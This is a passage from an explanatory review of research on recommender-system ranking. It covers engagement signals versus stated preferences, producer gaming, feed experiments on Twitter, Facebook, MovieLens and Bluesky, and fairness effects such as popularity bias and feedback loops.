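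The test also measures faithfulness differently from the theorem, which defines it as a difference in how often a behaviour occurs. The test uses a correlation, which need not be small for a rare reaction. The rates of rare reactions usually vary less in absolute terms, so dividing a correlation by a variance can raise their weights just because they are rare. This may help explain why "wow" did so well.

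The findings on misinformation and website quality are more persuasive, because those measures came from outside the reaction data. But they measure accuracy and reputation, and a user can value a silly video that has neither. Nobody saw the new rankings, so the test can't show how readers or publishers would have responded to them.

### Why gaming makes no difference in the model

Producers respond to rankings, as the Polish party said it had. But in the model of Milli and colleagues, putting less weight on behaviours that are easy to manipulate would not help users at all.

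Each producer in the model can put effort into attracting more of any behaviour, for instance by writing a more enticing headline. The model applies a penalty that rises with the square of the effort, and it gives both producers the same reward for coming first. Both therefore have the same incentive to use any trick, and they end up making the same effort. If each adds 0.1 to its predicted click rate, both scores rise by 0.075 under the best weights, so the better item's average lead stays at 0.30 and it still comes first 97.7% of the time.

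The most important assumption is that manipulation has the same downside for both producers. Suppose only the worse producer is willing to use clickbait, and this adds 0.2 to its click rate. Clicks now contain no information about which item is better. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the better item's lead falls to 0.15 and it comes first 84.1% of the time. Dropping clicks would bring that back to 92.1%. On a real platform, a careful newspaper has more to lose from clickbait than a clickbait farm does, because its reputation would suffer.

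The model also assumes that producers' effort changes an item's score but not its value to the user. Milli and colleagues note that their result would not hold if the effort improved the item. It would also fail if producers made their posts nastier to attract comments. Even if both sides did this equally and the ranking stayed the same, readers would have worse posts to choose from.

Producers also benefit from signals that are hard to game. In the model, their attempts to game the ranking cancel out, so all of that effort is wasted. They waste the least when gaming is hard, or when the better item is so far ahead that gaming can't change the order. Very noisy predictions also discourage gaming because they make the ranking mostly random. The weights that suit producers can therefore differ from those that suit users.

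A platform can also lower a signal's weight only for posts it suspects of manipulation. Mick reports that X now labels posts that push people to reply and, according to X's description of the label, doesn't count predicted replies towards those posts' rank. The public code is missing one switch, so Mick could not confirm that the rule is in force. If the rule works, honest posts still benefit from their replies, but the platform must be able to tell a provocative question from bait.

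### Learning what a behaviour is worth

All of this requires an estimate of each behaviour's faithfulness, and behavioural records don't contain one. A survey is the most direct source. Suppose a platform asks about 1,000 viewings, and people say they valued the item in 400 of them. They had clicked on 240 of the 400 valued items and on 240 of the 600 others. Those are rates of 60% and 40%, so clicks have a faithfulness of 0.2. (The formula printed in the appendix by Milli and colleagues divides both counts by the same total, which would give zero here. Their description in words matches the calculation above.)

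Without a survey, a platform can try to use an anchor, a behaviour whose relation to value it thinks it knows. Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt proposed this in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021), using Twitter's "see less often" button. They assumed that people rarely ask to see less of what they value, so the posts people reject this way are a sample of unwanted posts. The platform can use that sample to estimate how often people click on, like or share posts they don't want.

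A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose people click on 30% of all posts, but on only 20% of those they ask to see less of. If 60% of all posts are unwanted, then

0.30 = 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × click rate on valued posts

The click rate on valued posts is 45%, and clicks have a faithfulness of 0.25. But if 80% of posts are unwanted, the same records give a click rate of 70% on valued posts and a faithfulness of 0.50. The anchor therefore has to be combined with knowledge or an assumption about how common unwanted posts are.

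The method also works only if rejected posts are typical of unwanted posts. They won't be if people use the button mostly on posts that make them angry and scroll past the boring ones. If someone rejects a post because her feed has become repetitive, the rejection is unrelated to that post's value to her. And if people must open a post before they can reject it, every rejected post will have a click, which will make clicks seem a less reliable sign of value than they are.

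Milli, Belli and Hardt applied their full model, which allows more complicated relations between behaviours, to data from millions of Twitter users. They judged the results qualitatively, so the study doesn't show whether users would have agreed with the values the model assigned. The later test on Facebook links used a cruder form of the same method, with "love" as the anchor.

### Learning from return visits

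Another approach uses the timing of people's return visits. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues assume that both tempting and useful items bring people back, but that the effect of a tempting item fades quickly, while a useful item keeps the chance of another visit slightly higher for a long time. If so, the timing of visits contains information about value that clicks do not.

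They represent this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. In simplified form,

visit rate = usual rate + sum over past items of (pull × fast-fading term + usefulness × slow-fading term)

Suppose a video about a celebrity quarrel initially brings 100 extra visits a day per 1,000 viewers, and this effect halves every day. A bicycle repair guide initially brings only 10, but its effect halves every 20 days.

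| Extra visits per 1,000 viewers | Quarrel video | Bicycle guide |
|---|---|---|
| After one day | 72 | 10 |
| After one week | 143 | 62 |
| After 20 days | 144 | 144 |
| In the long run | 144 | 289 |

A company that measured next-day visits would strongly favour the quarrel, and it would still favour it after a two-week test. With enough visits, the model can estimate the fast and slow effects separately, so the company can rank by the slow one.

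This assumes that temptation fades quickly and usefulness lasts. But habits can also last, as Allcott and colleagues found when they paid people to use their apps less. A recommender that equated lasting effects with usefulness might reward videos that form unwanted habits. It would also misread students who return to TikTok every day only because their friends are there. And it could undervalue a useful bicycle repair video, because a viewer who has fixed the bicycle may have no reason to come back.

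Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, in which visits followed the model's own rules. The test shows that the calculation can recover the two effects when they exist in that form. On a real service, each item has a tiny effect on whether a user returns weeks later, and the user will have seen hundreds of others in the meantime. Even Bakhshi and colleagues' new ranking at Meta, which affected many videos at once, barely raised the number of sessions.

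Some company experiments support the idea that the length of a test matters. Cunningham and colleagues describe one in which YouTube lowered the rank of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group. Facebook did roughly the reverse for a random group of users, removing some of the measures that held back clickbait and other poor content. After a month those users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. These experiments changed whole categories of content at once, so they can't measure the value of a single video. But they show that weights chosen from a test of a few weeks can be wrong even for a company that cares only about how much people use its service.

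## Do people get better recommendations when rankings follow what they say?

How much people use a service is a weak test of whether its ranking is good for them, since most rankings are designed to increase use. Asking people about the items that different rankings show them is a more direct test. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this on Twitter (now X) for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

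A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked for each participant and hid them from view. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking, so the comparison with the most recent tweets separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of whom people choose to follow.

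The table gives the difference between the two timelines in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary. A positive number means the engagement timeline scored higher.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, a political tweet from the engagement timeline would be angrier than one from the chronological timeline about 70% of the time, and the reader would prefer the engagement tweet about 45% of the time. The ranking therefore had a large effect on the tone of political tweets and a modest effect on how much people valued them.

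The engagement timeline was also more partisan and contained more out-group animosity (hostility from one political side towards the other), both by 0.24 standard deviations. Its tweets made readers feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that a company keeps whichever ranking brings users back. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, the other three emotions in the survey.

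Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so their behaviour clearly favours it. Their answers favour it only slightly overall and go against it on politics. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also affected the chronological timeline, since people follow accounts that it has shown them. If those accounts are angrier than the ones people would have found on their own, the audit understates the ranking's effect.

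### A timeline made from people's answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to simulate a third timeline. Each tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The simulated timeline consisted of the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets the person had judged, with ties broken at random. Its tweets expressed more happiness, less anger, less partisanship and less animosity than those in the engagement timeline.

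Most of that improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from political opponents. The simulated timeline also had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about the same share of attacks on the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the simulated and engagement timelines. Following readers' stated preferences therefore showed them less disagreement. Politics may be unusual in this respect, because earlier research on Facebook found that ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

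The small pool of tweets may have made this drawback look worse than it would be on a real platform. People might welcome civil posts from opponents, but the twenty tweets may have included few of these, since Twitter had picked half of them for engagement. The researchers also tried breaking ties by placing hostile tweets last. This greatly reduced animosity without giving people more tweets from their own side, but it added a goal that users had not stated.

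The simulation overstates what a platform could achieve, because it used each person's real answer about each tweet, and a platform has to predict nearly all of those answers. If its predictions correlated with real answers at 0.2, the typical figure that one platform reported, it would get only about a fifth of the gain in how much people valued the tweets. Nobody used the simulated timeline, so the audit can't show whether people would have read it or returned to it.

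### What people would ideally read

People asked "Do you want to see tweets like this?" can answer based on what they want at the moment or what they would ideally want. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked about each separately. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. People rated how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to, as well as how inclined they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers used those inclinations to train one set of models to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

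In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to 42 of the posts, and each received a recommendation from the remaining ten articles. They were randomly assigned to be recommended the article they would most actually want, the one they would most ideally want, or any of the ten. People could then choose to read the recommended article or take a random one. Everyone went on to read the recommended article, so the opinions afterwards included those of people who had chosen the random one.

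The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. The figures are averages on a seven-point scale, except in the first row.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
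| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received ideal recommendations were also willing to pay 19% more per month for the service. The ideal models were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual models were more likely to recommend content about a paternity scandal.

People also said that they enjoyed the actual-preference articles more, so the conflict in this table is partly between two things people say, not only between what they say and what they click. A company that asks "did you enjoy this?" will build a different service from one that asks "are you better off?", even if both follow their users' answers.

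Khambatta and colleagues preregistered 11 predictions, and ten held, which makes a lucky result unlikely. But each person read one article in one sitting, the payment was hypothetical, and the difference in willingness to return was small. Readers of finance tips may also report being better off because the tips are meant to help them, even if they never act on them. On a real service, fewer people would open the ideal articles, so each reader would have to gain enough to make up for the readers lost.

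The method is practical because only the first 898 people had to state their ideals. The models estimated everyone else's from their reactions to posts. Meta's interest survey works much the same way.

### Ratings against actions on MovieLens

Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, compared the two kinds of signal on the film site MovieLens. In 2017, they randomly assigned 1,508 users to one of six recommenders, and each user took part for at least a month. One recommender predicted the star rating a user would give a film. Another used the same basic method to predict whether the user would take a positive action, such as opening the film's page, adding it to a wish list or rating it at least four stars. A third blended the two predictions and adjusted the blend as users responded.

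| | Predicting ratings | Predicting actions | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 | 14.1 |
| Further pages browsed per user | 41.8 | 72.6 | 48.4 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Average satisfaction | 2.89 | 3.03 | 3.00 |

A negative action was a rating of 3.5 stars or lower, or a tap on "not interested". Predicting actions doubled the rate of positive actions and multiplied the rate of negative ones by 2.6. Users who browsed more pages tended to be less satisfied, perhaps because they were struggling to find a film. The blend kept most of the extra engagement without significantly increasing that browsing.

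The recommenders did not differ significantly in user satisfaction or in how many times people visited the site. The satisfaction result is only weak evidence that they were equally good, because about 60 people per recommender answered each question. If answers typically varied by one point, the averages would have needed to differ by about 0.36 points to be statistically significant, and by more under the stricter correction the researchers used.

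The comparison also did not fully separate what people said from what they did, because high ratings counted as positive actions. One recommender estimated how much people would like a film, and the other estimated whether they would respond well to seeing it listed. MovieLens provides information about films but doesn't stream them, so neither measure shows whether people ended up watching films they enjoyed more.

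Another of the six recommenders learned to maximise the chance that a user would come back within a week. It did not bring people back more often, and its average satisfaction was the lowest of the six, at 2.62, though that difference could be due to chance. The method used a very simple model of how users change, so the result is better evidence that learning from return visits is difficult than that the idea is wrong.

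### Feeds that people design themselves

People can also state what they want by building a feed. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build one. Before being interviewed, participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more.

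In the interviews, each participant chose a fictional young person (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a conservative) and arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed for that person. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their total engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement-ranked feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. The participants' top posts also came from more trustworthy sources, and they judged their own feeds more satisfying.

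These feeds contained about as much political variety as the engagement feed, unlike the simulated timeline on Twitter. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Kim and colleagues deliberately supplied a balanced set of posts and participants were choosing for somebody else. A person may think that an undecided 18-year-old should hear from both parties and still skip the other party's posts in their own feed.

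The study is better evidence of how people reason about a feed than of how common the gap is. The researchers excluded people who showed no gap, although these were only four of the 38 who passed the other checks. Their definition of a gap was broad. It covered anyone who engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed and then gave that category one coin or none, even though an even split gives each post only 1.25 coins. The one-minute timer and the instruction to react instinctively would also have encouraged impulsive clicks.

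How well people describe what they want also affects the recommendations they get. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 people wrote a plain description of a feed they would like, such as one with unbiased news. Half then answered a chatbot's questions about the feed's purpose, the topics that belonged in it and the qualities a post should have. The other half received written advice to think about the same things and described the feed again. A language model used each description to pick from up to 20,000 posts from the social network Bluesky.

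Among people the chatbot interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the feed based on their first description, and 23% were neutral. Written advice made no clear difference, and preferences split almost evenly. So when a written request produces disappointing recommendations, the person may have left something out rather than been wrong about what they wanted. Popowski and colleagues did not include an engagement-ranked feed, so their experiment cannot show whether people would have preferred either of the description-based feeds to one.

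### The case for engagement

The best evidence for ranking by engagement comes from users whose feeds aren't ranked that way. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept groups of users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods. Those users spend much less time on the service and return less often, and the difference lasts for months or years. Twitter kept such a group starting in 2016, and its members saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

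*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 American election. Over three months, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The content was not clearly better. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, while uncivil content fell on Facebook. The proportion of "marginally abusive" tweets was also about 8% higher for Twitter's chronological group.

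Some of the lost time was probably time people did not want to spend, since many of them will set limits on their own use. Returning to a service is better evidence than time spent that it offers something, because people make a new decision each time, although habit and the fear of missing out also bring them back. The Twitter audit also offers weak support for the algorithm, since people asked about individual tweets slightly preferred its choices to the chronological ones.

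But these experiments compare a chronological feed with a company's complete ranking, which also includes quality scores and rules against certain kinds of content. The lower share of untrustworthy posts may come entirely from those additions rather than from predicted engagement. Participants at the 2024 workshop often found that the most engaging posts were lower in quality, particularly on politics and health.

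A chronological feed is also a poor stand-in for a ranking based on what people say they want. It uses one explicit signal, the list of accounts a person follows, and then gives the most space to the accounts that post most often. Its failure shows that follows are too crude a signal for ranking posts. A survey answer about a particular post contains much more information.

### Adding people's answers to engagement

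A platform's value model can include both engagement and people's survey answers. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to "is this worth your time?" when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022 it added a model that predicted dislikes from people's negative feedback, such as clicking the X to close a post. The share of posts that surveyed users called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. The 2020 and 2022 results come from internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In Meta's January 2026 test of its interest survey, engagement and survey ratings both rose.

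Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention. Other survey models were not, and the result depended on the wording of the question and the definition of retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the link.

Short and long tests can give different answers. Activity fell at first when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, and rose at first when Facebook removed some of its quality measures for a group of users, but both changes later reversed. Of Facebook's measures, those against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements made the most difference. Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks. On that schedule, a team judging by activity alone would have rejected YouTube's change and approved Facebook's.

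A likely explanation is that people learn slowly. One misleading video wastes a few minutes of a viewer's time, and she may watch dozens before she opens the app less often. This does not mean restraint is always better in the long run, because the losses from chronological feeds also lasted for years. Both tests changed how platforms used their own judgements of quality, which can differ from what users say they want.

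### Re-ranking live feeds

Researchers can now change a platform's ranking without the company's permission, using a browser extension that rearranges posts before they reach the user's screen. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used such an extension to alter the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American users for up to six months around the 2024 election. Their analysis covers 9,386 people, randomly assigned to the platforms' normal rankings or one of five alternatives.

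Two of the alternative rankings moved up posts that a classifier judged to be compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, a fourth chose political posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value, and the fifth added news from 95 credible outlets. All five test the effects of ranking posts by goals that researchers think are good for society, rather than by what users say they want.

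Together, the five rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. It rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so X's own ranking was evidently not maximizing the time these people spent there.

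However, an index of people's self-reported good experiences on the platforms fell slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. The ranking that added news was also one of only two that significantly reduced hostility by themselves, but a company that chose its ranking by asking users about their experience would probably have dropped it. This fits the Twitter audit, where following people's answers removed their opponents from the timeline. A ranking can give people more of what they want from a feed and less of what might help them get along, or the reverse.

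The rankings changed only what people saw on desktop computers, while most social media use happens on phones, so the full effects could be larger. Stray and colleagues also note a similar result from a shorter experiment. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) re-ranked feeds on X for ten days and found that moving polarising posts lower reduced the gap in warmth by 2.1 points.

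### Why well-being hardly moves

Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being. Gauthier and colleagues also found none when they switched people between X's two feeds for seven weeks. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking and found that general well-being was no different in a group that had gone six months without the change. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of unfavourable comparison with others by 2% but had no effect on well-being.

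Broad measures of this kind depend on health, money, work and family, and a new ranking changes only some of the posts in one app. Cunningham and colleagues report that effects on well-being and polarisation are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Effects that small require very large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations at the usual threshold, a simple comparison needs roughly

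people in each group = 16 ÷ d²

| True effect, in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 |

Surveying people both before and after the change reduces these numbers, but the smallest effects are still hard to find. Narrower questions work better. One platform at the workshop found it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but raising teenagers' general well-being was much harder.

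A tiny average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a ranking lowers the well-being of 2% of users by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else, the average falls by only 0.01 standard deviations. Diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Researchers could detect such harm by studying vulnerable users separately, if they can identify and recruit enough of them.

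Even a very large experiment cannot detect other effects, because they reach both groups. Suppose a ranking promotes angry posts, so publishers write angrier ones, and this makes everybody 0.10 standard deviations more hostile. Seeing the ranked feed adds another 0.01. Moving some users to a chronological feed removes only the 0.01, since they still read posts written for the ranking. The same problem applies to the students who would have paid to be rid of TikTok, because they objected to an app that everyone around them used.

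Past exposure causes a similar problem. If Gauthier and colleagues had only switched X's algorithm off, they might have concluded that it had no influence on people's political views.

None of this is evidence that the hidden effects exist. Testing for them would require changing the ranking for a whole university or town and comparing that place with others. Even then, publishers with a national audience would have little reason to write differently for one town.

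## Who is served worse when behaviour stands in for preference?

A ranking can work well on average and still serve some people badly. Suppose a video app knows only that 60% of its viewers prefer thrillers and 40% prefer documentaries. Its best guess for any one viewer is a thriller, so it recommends thrillers to everybody. This is unfair to viewers who prefer documentaries, because they get worse recommendations than the majority. It is also unfair to documentary makers, whose work is never recommended, even though viewers' preferences would warrant 40% of the recommendations.

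Researchers usually measure unfairness to users separately from unfairness to the people recommended, because either can occur without the other. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that a system may be equally accurate for two groups of users but recommend different kinds of items to each, which can reinforce stereotypes. On a social network, the people recommended include a user's own friends, whose posts compete for places in the feed.

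### Hurried clicks

People tend to favour their own group (those who share their race, religion or another salient trait) over the out-group (everyone else), and more so when they choose quickly. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automating Automaticity* that a recommender trained on hurried choices will therefore learn more prejudice than its users would endorse on reflection.

In their model, u is how much a user would value a post on reflection, and b is the user's bias against out-group authors. Hurried choices have a higher b than careful ones. The probability of a click is

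own-group author: 1/(1 + e^(−u))

out-group author: 1/(1 + e^(−u × (1 − b)))

| Value of the post (u) | Own-group author | Out-group author, b = 0.1 | Out-group author, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The top row shows the effect that Agan and colleagues have in mind. But the formula reverses this effect for posts with a negative u, so a biased user clicks on them more often when the author is from the out-group. This matters because any item that people choose less than half the time has a negative u. In the researchers' own experiment, people chose about 18% of the films available to them, which implies a u of about −1.5. Subtracting b from u would avoid the problem. With b at 0.5, the click rates for an out-group author would be 0.62 when u is 1 and 0.18 when u is −1. The argument still holds with this correction,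 because it depends only on the general idea that haste adds bias.

A recommender can also spread bias from some users to others, because it predicts clicks on a new post from the average for similar posts. Suppose all users click on own-group posts 73% of the time. Half of them click on out-group posts just as often, but the other half do so only 62% of the time. A system that can't tell these users apart predicts 73% for own-group posts and 68% for out-group posts, so it ranks own-group posts higher even for users who have no bias. Sorting adds to the effect, because a gap of two percentage points in predicted clicks puts the own-group post first every time if the posts are otherwise identical.

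### Choosing films against the clock

To test the model, Agan and colleagues asked 981 Americans to choose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a real review and a randomly assigned name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty of time. Others had five minutes, were told this was not much time, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds.

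Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the reviewer appeared to be from their own group, while hurried participants were 3.1 points more likely. The researchers then trained one recommender on each set of choices. The one trained on hurried choices ranked films reviewed by own-group members an average of 2.7 places higher than films reviewed by out-group members, compared with about one place higher for the one trained on unhurried choices.

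A second experiment with 753 white men did not reproduce the effect of haste. The own-group advantage was 0.5 points for hurried participants and 0.8 for the rest, and either figure could be due to chance. The recommenders trained on these choices still favoured own-group reviewers, by 3.3 places when trained on hurried choices and 1.9 when trained on unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues correctly conclude that an algorithm can have a detectable bias even when the choices it learned from show none. But a recommender also learns chance differences in its training data, so although the experiment is good evidence that ranking magnifies small differences, it gives little reason to think haste caused them.

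In a third experiment, 757 white men chose in a hurry from a list ordered either randomly or by the hurried recommender from the second experiment. The recommender's list put own-group reviewers about eight places higher. The own-group advantage in people's choices rose from under one percentage point to about four, because people pick from the top. Agan and colleagues call this a double penalty, in which out-group reviewers lose once when people choose and again when the ranking makes them harder to find.

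### Two Facebook algorithms

The researchers also audited Facebook, comparing News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, respondents said they gave more thought to adding a friend than to reacting to a post, so the model predicts more bias in News Feed.

Participants shared their screens with an interviewer over Zoom. They rated how much they wanted to see each friend's post among the first 60 posts in their feed, from 1 to 7. The interviewer noted each friend's apparent race in the United States, or religion (Hindu or Muslim) in India. The table shows how much higher Facebook ranked posts by people from the participant's own group, after accounting for the participant's ratings.

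| | Participants | Own-group advantage, in places |
|---|---|---|
| News Feed, United States | 662 | 1.19 |
| Friend suggestions, United States | 436 | None detected |
| News Feed, India | 200 | 1.11 |
| Friend suggestions, India | From the same 200 | None detected |

One place in 60 is a small advantage, but the feed also responded only weakly to what people said they wanted. In the American data, a post that a participant wanted one standard deviation more ranked 1.69 places higher, so having an own-group author raised a post about as much as 0.7 standard deviations of stated preference. For friend suggestions, the American data rule out an own-group advantage of more than about 0.2 places, while the less precise Indian data allow up to 0.84.

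The audits show a gap between News Feed's order and people's ratings, but they don't establish that haste explains it. The two algorithms differ in many other ways. People may interact most with close friends, who are more often of their own race, and Facebook may rank posts by closeness. Agan and colleagues found that the gap remained when they set family members aside, but this doesn't rule out closeness to friends as the explanation. Interviewers also asked different questions about the two algorithms. For friend suggestions, they asked how familiar each person was, not how much the participant wanted to add them. The audit also covered only the order of the first 60 suggestions. If Facebook had kept out-group members off the list, the order of the remaining suggestions could still have looked fair.

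Participants may also have told interviewers that they wanted to see a Black friend's posts out of politeness, when they would rather not. Agan and colleagues persuasively reply that participants didn't know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 they asked guessed it. They add that politeness should have affected the friend suggestions too. This is less convincing, because "how familiar are you with this person?" is a factual question that gives people little reason to be polite.

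The researchers also looked for a double penalty on Facebook. Own-group authors wrote 44.7% of the posts that participants most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts in their feeds, and 59.9% of the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. Bias seems to grow at each step, but the last figure comes from only about 100 people. Own-group authors also wrote 60.1% of all the posts by people in the main American data, so their share of reactions may not reflect favouritism.

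Ranking by stated preferences would help out-groups only if people treat them better in their considered choices than in their automatic reactions. That seems to hold for race and religion in these audits, where participants rated own-group and out-group posts very similarly. It did not hold for politics in the Twitter audit, where ranking by stated preferences showed people fewer posts from their political opponents. This is probably because many people would be ashamed to avoid a friend because of race but see nothing wrong with avoiding supporters of the other party.

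### Popular items and heavy users

Behavioural data can also be unfair without any prejudice, because there is much more of it for some items and people than for others. Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, report that about 20% of the films in a MovieLens dataset received around 65% of the ratings. A model trained on such data learns a lot about popular films and little about the rest.

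Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend popular items more often than their popularity warrants. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, 2020) distinguishes its effects on users, whose recommendations drift from their tastes, from its effects on suppliers, such as musicians and film directors, who lose exposure. Viewers with niche tastes have the most to lose. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) adds that creators may censor themselves to suit the algorithm, and that niche creators may leave the platform.

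Heavy users have a similar advantage. Suppose 10 people each watch 500 videos a month and 90 people each watch 20.

| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 90 |
| Videos watched | 5,000 | 1,800 |
| Share of the training data | 74% | 26% |

A model that minimises its average error per video will mostly fit the tastes of ten heavy users. This matters more because some heavy use comes from habit and weak self-control, rather than from people being especially happy with what they watched. A platform could count each person equally instead of each view, but it would then rely more on people it knows little about.

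*Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018), which examines how often recommenders suggest books by women, points out that recommenders do not always pass on the patterns in their input. A platform therefore has to check its recommendations as well as its data for imbalances.

### How small gaps grow

Recommendations produce the next round of training data, so an early advantage can grow. Suppose an app has two equally good guides to mending a bicycle gear, and users click each one 10% of the times they see it. By luck, guide A has 12 clicks and guide B has 10, and the app always shows the guide with more clicks. After another 1,000 showings, A has about 112 clicks and B still has 10. An engineer who saw only these totals might think that A was 11 times as popular.

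These loops can be useful when an item is popular because it is good. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies, says the difficulty is distinguishing this popularity from popularity the system created. In the bicycle example, an engineer could tell the two apart by showing both guides equally often for a while.

Feedback loops also affect users. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated several recommenders learning from choices they had influenced. Under all of them, each person's consumption became steadily less varied. How often people accepted recommendations affected the initial level of variety more than its rate of decline. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) argues that recommendations get progressively worse for groups the system has little data on, and suggests showing people more varied items when the system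 is unsure what they like.

People who get poor recommendations may also leave. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a platform where a new user replaces each one who leaves. One of the two groups fell from 504 people, about half of all users, to 89, or 8.9%, after 10,000 steps. In both groups, the people most interested in what the platform offered stayed. A survey of current users would therefore have made the platform look better than a survey of everyone who had tried it.

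Suggesting two groups equally often does not necessarily stop the gap in their network sizes from growing. Akpinar and colleagues simulated a friend-suggestion system with 1,000 members, 65% of them in a majority group. In one version, members of both groups had to appear in suggestions equally often on average, with higher positions counting for more. The gap between the groups' average network sizes still grew. In the simulation, people connect more readily with those who resemble them or share their contacts, and people with large networks receive suggestions more often. The same number of suggestions therefore produces more connections for the majority, and those connections make its later suggestions more successful.

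This result follows from assumptions about how people connect, and a real network may behave differently. But it limits what we can conclude from the Facebook audit, because friend suggestions that look fair on one day could still contribute to unequal networks over several years.

### Whose recommendations are less accurate?

In *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) compared how well standard recommenders served people of different ages and genders in two datasets from different domains. Accuracy differed between groups, but smaller groups did not always do worse, so group size doesn't fully explain who gets poor recommendations.

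*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2021) repeated and extended this work. It found that recommendations were less accurate for women than for men, and that accuracy fell steadily with users' age. Usage and the popularity of users' choices were good predictors of accuracy, and both varied between demographic groups. Part of the gap may therefore arise because a recommender needs plenty of data and does best with mainstream tastes. Poor recommendations may also cause low use, in which case the loop described above would sustain the gap.

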